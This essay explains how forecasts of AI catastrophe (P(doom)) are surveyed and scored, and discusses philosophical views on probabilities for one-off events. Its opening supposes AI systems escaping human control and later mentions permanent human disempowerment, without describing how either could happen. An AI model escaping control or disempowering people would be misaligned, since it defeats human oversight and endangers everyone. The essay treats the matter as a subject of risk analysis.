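# Can probabilities for unprecedented AI catastrophes ever be checked?

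## What are the numbers, and how are forecasts normally checked?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on a global scale caused by artificial intelligence. People worry that AI systems could escape human control, that criminals or states could use AI to build weapons, that companies and countries could race each other into deploying unsafe systems, or that an accident could cause a catastrophe. No AI disaster of that size has happened, but researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have estimated its probability, which journalists often call P(doom), for "probability of doom". Individual estimates range from 0% to 100%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions, so each estimate should be reported with the question that was asked.

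### Estimates as of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel). Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely a global catastrophe was, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. With about eight billion people on Earth, that is over 800 million deaths. The panel made separate forecasts for a catastrophe from any source and one directly caused by AI. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any source, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026)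 reports these figures and compares them with four leading AI models' answers to a similar question. The models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe was higher, at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

Perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet this threshold, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on an earlier study with the same 10% bar. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

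The experts' 5% also averages over very different futures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

AI safety leaders gave much higher numbers in February 2026. Fifty-nine attendees of a summit on existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future) answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question does not mention AI, so answers should include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One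 put extinction below 10% and most of the rest of their estimate on a loss of control that might not be bad. Another did not count any future in which human preferences still had a major influence. The sample was far from random, since people rarely attend such a summit unless they already think the danger is serious.

Some researchers have also published their own figures, usually in a sentence or two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026) took this remark as his starting point in *The problem with P(doom)*. Notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of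 OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers estimated the probability that further progress in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 AI models the same question. Their answers clustered around 10%, but he thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

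The other study is a forecasting tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives a median of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. In the published paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

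| Who answered, and when | The event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any source | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, directly caused by AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | The same, with AI as the proximate cause | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any source | 2100 | 25% |
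| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | none | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |

Some of the spread between forecasts comes from how the question is worded. The 2022 superforecasters' answers give a rough idea of how much, because the same people answered several versions. They gave a 2.13% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and less than a fifth of that, 0.38%, to human extinction caused by AI by the same date. Changing the deadline made a much larger difference. They gave AI-caused extinction by 2030 a 0.0001% chance, 3,800 times lower than their figure for 2100. Wording doesn't explain the whole spread, though, because the AI experts in that tournament answered the identical extinction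 question and gave a probability eight times higher.

Studies define "catastrophic" differently. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. That study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The death threshold in the LEAP question is about 800 times higher, so the two sets of figures do not conflict.

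### Settling a question and scoring the answer

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work gave rise to the term "superforecaster", noticed early on that experts tend to make predictions too vague to be wrong. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. The result is a settled question, meaning one whose answer is known and has to be accepted even by people who disagreed beforehand.

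Forecasting questions need careful wording to make clear which events count. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a yes, because the models were already out and the question was about initial release.

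Other forecasts can be checked on a set date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a forecast of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and within three weeks of the survey's opening a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

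Neither the 2023 survey of AI researchers nor Irving, who gave 50%, set a deadline. With no deadline, extinction would settle the question, but no number of years without it could show that it will never happen.

Once a question settles, the forecast gets a score. The simplest widely used score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 90% and another gives it 60%. If it happens, the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.81 and 0.36. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher is better.

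| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happens | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 60% | happens | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| 90% | does not happen | 0.81 | −2.303 |
| 60% | does not happen | 0.36 | −0.916 |

The Brier and log scores penalize extreme errors very differently. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%, and no Brier score can exceed 1. The log scores for the same two forecasts are −6.9 and −4.6, and the log score falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero, reaching minus infinity for a forecast of 0%.

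Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 60% likely but is tempted to say 90% to sound decisive. If she reports 60%, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 90%, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, if she believes q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p = q.

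Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and she would do best by exaggerating. Her honest 60% would give her an average penalty of 0.48, while claiming 100% would give her only 0.40.

### What many forecasts show that one cannot

Scores on single questions are noisy because events correctly judged unlikely still sometimes happen. Forecasters therefore usually look at two properties of a whole collection of forecasts. Calibration means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

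Suppose three people forecast rain for the same twenty days. It rains on seven of the ten days that start cloudy and on two of the ten that start clear.

| Forecaster | Says on the ten cloudy days (rain on 7) | Says on the ten clear days (rain on 2) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Ben | 45% | 45% | 0.248 |
| Caro | 95% | 5% | 0.228 |

Ana does well on both calibration and discrimination. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he forecast 45% every day and it rained on nine of the twenty days, but his forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Caro sorts the days exactly as Ana does but is badly overconfident. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so Ana has the best score.

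If we keep only one of the twenty days, a cloudy morning on which it rained, Caro's Brier score is 0.0025, Ana's is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.3025. Caro, the most overconfident of the three, now ranks first. We also can't check whether Ana's 70% was calibrated. Calibration compares a probability with a frequency, and a single day gives no useful frequency, since it can only be 0% or 100%.

Ten days are also too few to reliably tell a perfectly calibrated forecaster from a mediocre one. If the true chance of rain on each cloudy day is 70%, and the days are independent, exactly seven of ten will be wet only about 27% of the time, and anything from five to nine is unremarkable. A mediocre forecaster who says 70% will sometimes get exactly seven wet days by luck.

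Formal comparisons between forecasters are affected by the same noise. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals scored an average of 0.26 points higher per question on the site's own scale. Scores varied so much from question to question that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by luck about 93% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which luck could not plausibly explain. Such comparisons can distinguish between forecasters if their skill differs enough and there are enough settled questions to average over.

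### Where AI catastrophe departs from rain

Four features of an AI catastrophe stand in the way of this kind of check. The first is that the forecast concerns a single event. Ana's 70% can be grouped with nine other 70% forecasts about similar days, but the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 has no such group and will be tested by only one outcome.

The low probabilities would also make checking difficult even if there were many comparable events. Someone who gives 0.38% to each of 263 separate events should expect about one of them to happen. A checker would need thousands of such cases to tell a well-calibrated 0.38% from one that is slightly off, whereas twenty days of 70% forecasts already give some evidence of their calibration.

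Most of the figures above are also hard to check because they refer to 2100, which is 74 years away. Most of the people who supplied them will not live to see the outcome. Forecasts for nearer dates can be checked sooner, but their probabilities tend to be lower. The LEAP experts gave 5% for 2100 but 0.3% for 2030. Williams's estimate of 70% within three years is unusual because it is both high and near-term, but it applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it can't be checked if either happens.

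The last obstacle is that there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people able to check them. Extinction would leave no one, and permanent disempowerment might leave survivors with no control over anything, including record-keeping. If AI caused human extinction by 2030, the log score would heavily penalize the forecasts made in 2022. The superforecasters' 0.0001% would score −13.8 and the AI experts' 0.02% would score −8.5, which is a very large difference for log scores. But no one would be alive to calculate them, so an extinction forecast can only ever be scored if extinction doesn't happen.

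## What does a probability say about an event that can happen only once?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. It is hard to say what would make this estimate true. Neither survival nor extinction would prove it wrong, because a 3% chance of extinction means that survival is likely and extinction is possible. The estimate must therefore be about something other than the outcome, and philosophers and statisticians disagree over whether that is a frequency, a tendency in the world or somebody's belief.

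### Frequencies

On the simplest view, a probability is a proportion in an actual group. If 30 of the 1,000 bulbs in a warehouse are faulty, a bulb from that warehouse has a 3% probability of being faulty. But as Alan Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however biased it is. The years up to 2100 also happen only once, so the frequency of AI-caused extinction in them will be 0% or 100%. On this view, a 3% estimate of that risk is false whatever happens.

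In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises confined his theory to what he called mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. The theory's basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of results in which the proportion of each result approaches a fixed limit as the sequence goes on. That limit must also stay the same in any subsequence selected by a rule. In deciding whether to include a result, the rule may use earlier results but not that result itself.

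Suppose a coin fell heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on forever. The proportion of heads would settle at one half, but someone who looked only at the tosses right after a tail would see nothing but heads. The sequence is therefore not a collective. In a collective, selecting tosses by such a rule does not change the proportion of heads, which is why a gambler cannot improve the odds at roulette by choosing when to bet. For von Mises, the probability of heads is the proportion that a collective settles at, and it belongs to the whole sequence, not to any one toss.

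Von Mises applied the same reasoning to people. An insurer can state a probability of death for a large class, such as insured men of forty-one in a given country. But he wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one person, even if we know that person's health in detail. On his theory, the extinction sentence doesn't state a probability either, so it is neither true nor false, and nothing could check it.

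Critics answer that von Mises's theory rules out too much. Hájek points out that a million people are not an infinite sequence either, so the theory, taken strictly, cannot give even the insurer a probability. A defender can treat the infinite sequence as an idealization of a very long real one. That works for the insurer, who has thousands of deaths to count, but there is no long run of AI transitions to idealize.

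Another way to treat the probability of a unique event as a frequency is to imagine history running many times and count the runs in which AI kills everyone. The statistician Philip Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this metaphysical probability and finds it "closer to science fiction than to real science", since nobody can observe more than one universe. He does think it useful as a picture, such as a page showing a hundred possible futures with three coloured red. Some people interpret probabilities this way unprompted. Gigerenzer and colleagues, whose 2005 study Dawid describes, asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. A young woman in Athens replied that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them.

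Several people in Berlin and New York thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Someone who misread the 3% in the same way would think that 3% of experts expect extinction. The 3% is the median of the probabilities the experts gave, which could be 3% even if no expert expected extinction.

### Tendencies

Physicists assign probabilities to single events. A particular radium atom has a one-half probability of decaying within 1,600 years, and this looks like a fact about the atom, whatever anyone believes. To make sense of such statements, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a propensity, a tendency in a physical situation to produce an outcome. At first he tied propensities to repeatable experiments, so that a coin-tossing set-up had a propensity to produce a certain frequency of heads in the long run. He later treated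 a propensity as a property of the whole situation on a single occasion.

On Popper's later view, the claim that extinction has a 3% probability is true if the world, as it stands, has a 3% tendency to lead to extinction. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are then competing estimates of one true value, so at least one group is wrong.

The sentence would also need a date, because tendencies change. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 100% on arrival at 11:49. Similarly, the chance of extinction by 2100 could have been 3% in 2022 and something quite different in 2026, without any forecaster being mistaken. Lewis also held that chances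 between 0% and 100% cannot exist in a deterministic world. If physical laws already fix the future, the chance of extinction is now either 0% or 100%, and every published figure in between is wrong as a statement of chance.

Nobody can check a tendency of this kind from one outcome. Someone who thinks the propensity is 3% and someone who thinks it is 30% both expect humanity to survive. In *Varieties of propensity* (2000), Donald Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities are untestable and so "metaphysical rather than scientific". He argues for a long-run version, in which only repeatable conditions have propensities, and a propensity is a tendency to produce frequencies close to the probability over many repetitions. An experimenter can test this, at least approximately, by repeating the conditions and counting the outcomes. But nobody can rerun the century from 2022,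 so on Gillies's version the extinction sentence has no propensity to describe, which puts him close to von Mises on this case.

Dawid similarly complains that there is little guidance on how to assess propensities in general except by going back to frequencies. Physicists know the half-life of radium, for example, because they have observed enormous numbers of radium atoms, and they treat the next atom as one more of the same. Without those observations, a claim about a single atom would be a guess. Dawid goes further and denies that objective risks for individual cases exist at all.

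Scientific bodies publish probabilities for events that happen only once. Dawid's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in 2013 judged it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The panel defines that phrase as a probability of at least 95%. There was only one twentieth century, so 95% cannot be a proportion of centuries, and Dawid asks what kind of probability it could be.

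### Degrees of belief

The probability of an event that can happen only once is usually interpreted as a credence, a person's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that we can measure degrees of belief by the odds a person would accept on a bet. Bruno de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in AI-caused extinction by 2100 is 3% would consider three cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it occurs.

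On this reading, "there is a 3% probability" means "I believe it to degree 3%", and it is true if the speaker does believe it to that degree. The expert who says 3% and the superforecaster who says 0.38% can both be telling the truth, because each is describing their own belief. An interviewer could check whether they are sincere and consistent.

Even that check is hard to apply to extinction. Hájek recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The money would have been worthless to him, because he could win it only if the world ended. People would therefore offer almost nothing for such a bet, however likely they thought the end was, and a seller could safely accept any price. One solution is to ask which odds the person considers fair to both sides, whether or not they would place the bet.

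Ramsey also had a more general method, which infers beliefs from preferences without payouts. Suppose someone values an ordinary future at 0, a somewhat poorer future without advanced AI at −3, and extinction at −100. She is indifferent between getting the poorer future for certain and a gamble that brings extinction if AI proves lethal and the ordinary future otherwise. Her credence p in lethal AI must then satisfy −3 = p × (−100), which gives 3%. But if she values extinction at −10,000, the same indifference implies a credence of only 0.03%. An observer who knows only that she is indifferent can't tell which credence she holds. Ramsey proposed measuring a person's values first, by offering gambles on events she considers exactly as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads.

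A forecaster's credences must be consistent with one another. Suppose she gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 3% and survival a probability of 98%. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens, for 3 cents and 98 cents. She spends $1.01 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses a cent whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call credences coherent if nobody can make one against them. Coherence also requires that extinction by 2050 be no more probable than extinction by 2100, and that extinction caused by AI be no more probable than an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity.

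These requirements can expose an inconsistent forecaster, but they barely limit any single estimate. A forecaster who gives extinction 3% and survival 97% is coherent, and so is one who gives 70% and 30%, or 0.0001% and 99.9999%. De Finetti and his followers also required people to revise their credences by a fixed rule when they learn something new, but otherwise let them start with any coherent credences. Hájek remarks that this allows beliefs "that we would normally call crazy".

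People who argue over these figures usually think they are doing more than comparing states of mind. A superforecaster who tells an AI expert that 3% is too high means that the evidence doesn't support it. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think there is a fact about how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, just as the evidence in a criminal case may strongly support a suspect's guilt whatever the jury thinks. On this view, "the probability of extinction is 3%" is true if present evidence supports extinction to degree 3%, and checking it means examining the evidence and the reasoning. However, Williamson does not offer a procedure for measuring this support, and others doubt that such probabilities exist.

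### From known chances to credences

Lewis believed in both credences and chances, and he connected them with a rule he named the Principal Principle. Under this rule, if you know the chance of an event, your credence in the event should equal that chance. He wrote this as C(A | XE) = x, where C is a reasonable person's initial credence, A is the event, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears directly on the outcome, such as a witness's report of how a coin landed.

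If you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, your credence in heads on the next toss should be 50%, even if 86 of the last 100 tosses were heads. That record is a good reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but it should change your credence only by changing your belief about the coin's chance of heads.

If you are unsure of an event's chance, your credence in the event should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone gives credence 27% to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

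By the same arithmetic, experts with very different views of the world can arrive at the same probability of extinction. One may be sure that the chance is 3%. Another may be 97% sure that there is no chance at all and 3% sure that extinction is already unavoidable. A third may be 90% sure that the chance is 1% and 10% sure that it is 21%. All three should report 3%, but they would react differently to news.

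People can apply the Principal Principle once they know a chance, or have opinions about what it might be, but as Dawid complains, it gives them no way to find out what the chance is. His statement of the rule begins with someone who learns the chance of an event, followed by the aside "(don't ask how!)".

### How frequencies can correct beliefs

For repeatable events, de Finetti found a way to get from beliefs to frequencies without assuming that chances exist. It starts from a modest judgement called exchangeability. Suppose someone is about to watch a long series of tosses of an unfamiliar coin, and has a credence for every possible sequence of results. Her credences are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to them, so that she finds heads-heads-tails-tails-heads-tails-heads exactly as likely as any other sequence of four heads and three tails. Her credences would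 not be exchangeable if she suspected that the coin was becoming more biased as it wore down.

De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable credences about an endless series of tosses must be certain that the proportion of heads will settle towards some limit, although she may have no idea what the limit is. If she learned the limit, she would also have to use it as her credence for each toss and treat the tosses as independent. She therefore reasons as if the coin had an unknown chance of heads, and her credence for the next toss is an average over the possible values of that chance, as in Lewis's example.

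This makes her beliefs open to correction. Two people might both regard the tosses as exchangeable but start with different opinions. The first reasons as though he had seen one head and one tail, so he starts with a 50% probability of heads. The second reasons as though she had seen one head and nine tails, so she starts with 10%. They then watch the same coin, which comes up heads three times out of four.

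| Tosses so far | Heads so far | First person's credence in heads next | Second person's credence in heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 75 | 74.5% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Their initial disagreement was a matter of opinion, but after a thousand tosses it has almost disappeared. Both of their credences now match the frequency, so it would be pedantic to insist that 75% describes only their states of mind.

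Exchangeability is a judgement made from limited knowledge, and learning more can overturn it. Dawid imagines a large group of students sitting an exam. If you know nothing about them individually, you can treat them as exchangeable, and the group's failure rate is a sensible credence that any one of them will fail. Once you learn that one student, Karl, is unusually bright, you still believe that the group has a failure rate, but that rate is no longer the right credence for him.

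AI-caused extinction does not belong to a series of similar events. Treating each year as a toss, with extinction as heads, would not supply one, because exchangeability requires that the order of the years not matter, and hardly anyone thinks AI was as dangerous in 1950 as it may be in 2050. The series would also stop at the first head, so nobody could watch the proportion settle. Two forecasters who start at 0.38% and 3% therefore have no run of similar events that would bring their estimates together. They could look for other events that they regard as similar, such as the arrival of earlier technologies, but they know a great deal that sets AI apart, as they do with Karl. Hájek believes that choosing the comparison group is a difficulty for every interpretation of probability, not only the frequency view.

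Dawid himself forms a personal probability for the single case and lets other people judge him by his record. He has proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, so a long record of miscalibration discredits the forecaster's whole way of assigning probabilities. If the record is good, others may have what he calls "limited confidence" in the next forecast.

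### Are the numbers worth giving?

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further than Dawid in defending probabilities for one-off events. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) begins with language. Everyone accepts that an engineer may call a landing on Mars by 2050 "very unlikely", but the same words describe a landing on Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which are unlikely to different degrees. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, though a space agency might plan quite differently for each. Percentages can express these differences on a familiar scale with a hundred grades.

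Some people complain that a percentage implies more knowledge than anyone has, but Alexander replies that a probability doesn't measure knowledge. A person should give 50% to heads on a fair coin and also on a coin that they think is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask. This is a good reason to keep the number, but also to publish it with an account of the evidence. Lewis observed that a credence based on a known chance is resilient, meaning that further admissible evidence won't shift it. The 50% for the fair coin is resilient, while a few tosses could overturn the 50% for the biased one. An expert's 3% for extinction is much more like the estimate for the biased coin.

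Alexander also thinks the right answer would be 50% if we knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world. This is harder to defend, because someone who distinguishes extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither would, by the same reasoning, give each a third. Hájek illustrates the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides under six inches. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either assumption. But Alexander uses the 50% only to argue that nobody is that ignorant. We know, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that people have described ways in which AI might.

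Alexander's main argument is that good forecasters' numbers behave like probabilities. He imagines Samotsvety, a well-calibrated team with a strong forecasting record, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Other skilled forecasters would independently reach a similar number. The number would change sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. If the number does everything a probability does, Alexander sees no reason not to call it one. Anyone who objects to the word can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

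The extinction figures lack some of these properties. The 17% has a track record behind it, but the only extinction forecasts that have resolved covered short periods, and humanity survived them all. Skilled forecasters also disagree about extinction, and the estimates from the two groups in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. Forecasters can still revise their figures sensibly in response to news, but that is much weaker evidence that the figures are near the right level.

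A critic in Popper's tradition rejects the argument even for ordinary forecasts. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2020 reply in an exchange of letters, a machine-learning researcher responds to Alexander's earlier writing on the subject. The researcher holds that an objective probability has to come from something we can measure, such as repeated tosses or decaying atoms. A war in Korea within ten years either will happen or won't, and there is nothing to count. (Popper himself came to accept objective probabilities for single events. The critic draws on his theory of knowledge, in which people learn by proposing ideas and criticizing them.)

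In 2019 Alexander made 37 predictions at 80% confidence, and 31 of them came true. The critic sees this good calibration as a fact about Alexander, one we could have learned just as well by giving him a quiz on history and geography and asking how confident he was in each answer.

Suppose a quiz contestant is right on about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence, and she is 80% confident that the Treaty of Utrecht dates from 1713. A listener who knows nothing about the treaty learns something about its date as well as about her, and can reasonably adopt her credence, provided that this question is like the others in the quiz. That condition is a judgement of exchangeability, applied to her answers instead of to coin tosses. A forecaster's probability of extinction is informative in the same way only if extinction resembles the questions on which the forecaster has a record, which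 is a much bigger assumption.

The critic also worries that numbers can take the place of arguments. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord started from an expert view that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. The critic imagines a second expert who replies that the chance is 0.00001%, and a third who puts it more than a thousand times higher than one half. Coherence rules out only the third figure, since no probability can exceed 100%. If the experts offer only numbers, we can't find out who is right. Alexander replies that a probability is the result of reasoning and not a substitute for it. He compares reporting that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives AI catastrophe 20% to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, anyone who wants the reasons can read the experts' work. Both sides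 would therefore send the reader to the reasons.

They differ more over the distant future. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* separates events such as volcanic eruptions, which will happen whatever people learn about them, from events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Malthus predicted mass starvation but could not foresee the discoveries that would prevent it, and the critic puts forecasts about superintelligent AI in the same group. Someone who treats probabilities as credences can answer that 3% was only a judgement on the evidence available in 2022, and that new discoveries would be a reason to revise it. The figure is then still meaningful, but it may soon change because it depends on undiscovered safety methods.

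Like Alexander, the critic thinks the danger from AI calls for action. The critic's reason is that the case for doing nothing did not withstand criticism.

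## Which past events could an AI catastrophe be compared with?

Most of the probabilities that people rely on come from counting similar cases. A car insurer, for example, bases your premium on how often drivers like you have crashed. Statisticians call the set of similar cases a reference class, and the frequency of the event within it a base rate. For one-off events, forecasters look for similar past events, take the base rate as a first estimate, and adjust it for whatever makes the new case different. For an AI catastrophe, this first estimate could be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on which past events the forecaster picks.

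### One person, several classes

The English logician John Venn, who described this difficulty in 1866, imagined an Englishman called John Smith who has consumption (tuberculosis) and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine consumptives in ten. Both statistics can be true, since consumptive Englishmen are a minority of each group. Smith should stay at home if he is counted as an Englishman, but go if he is counted as a consumptive. Venn pointed out that neither figure settles his prospects, because nearly all consumptive Englishmen might die in Madeira or nearly all might recover.

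A doctor would probably judge Smith's chances by his lung disease, because it matters more to his health than his birthplace does. Venn agreed, but noted that this relies on knowledge about the causes of illness, which neither statistic contains. It would be better to collect separate figures for Englishmen with consumption, which an insurer with enough customers could do.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its standard formulation, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible when one class is part of another. For example, figures for thirty-year-old smokers are a better guide to a thirty-year-old smoker than figures for all thirty-year-olds. But the more closely a class matches John Smith, the fewer people it contains and the less reliable its statistics tend to be, and the narrowest class contains only him. The advice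 leaves open how many cases are enough, and it doesn't help when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the overlap with the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Overall, 99% of the people at the rodeo failed to pay, compared with only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class we put him in, and there are no statistics for people in both groups.

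The answer need not even lie between 10% and 99%. Overall there are 99 non-payers for every payer. Among the Scouts there is one non-payer for every nine payers, so being a Scout divides the odds of not having paid by 891. Among the Canadians there is one non-payer for every two payers, so being Canadian divides the odds by 198. If the two facts are independent signs of honesty, we should divide by both, and Alfred's odds of not having paid fall to 99 / (891 × 198), or about 1 in 1,800. That is a probability of 0.06%, far below any of the three base rates. But if Canadian Scouts usually go to rodeos to sneak in, the probability could be close to 100%. Combining the classes requires an assumption about how they interact, which we can't get from the three percentages.

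### A problem for every kind of probability

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival accounts have versions of it. The classical account defines an event's probability as the share of equally possible cases in which it occurs, so the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as with the cube factory. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence we include. The long-run propensity account ties probabilities to repeatable conditions, so we have to decide which of John Smith's circumstances to repeat.

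Treating probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, does not solve the reference class problem, as Devanesan (2023) explains in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. If a doctor tells a patient that her risk of a stroke is 10%, and his credence should reflect the evidence, he still has to decide which groups of patients to learn from. Suppose he knows how each of two drugs affects people who take it alone, and his patient takes both. The drugs might reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm together. Devanesan holds that the doctor has no rational way to arrive at a credence unless he knows something about how they interact. AI raises a similar difficulty, since it is a new technology and may also become more intelligent than the people who built it. Even good statistics on each of those classes would not be enough to predict what happens when something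 belongs to both.

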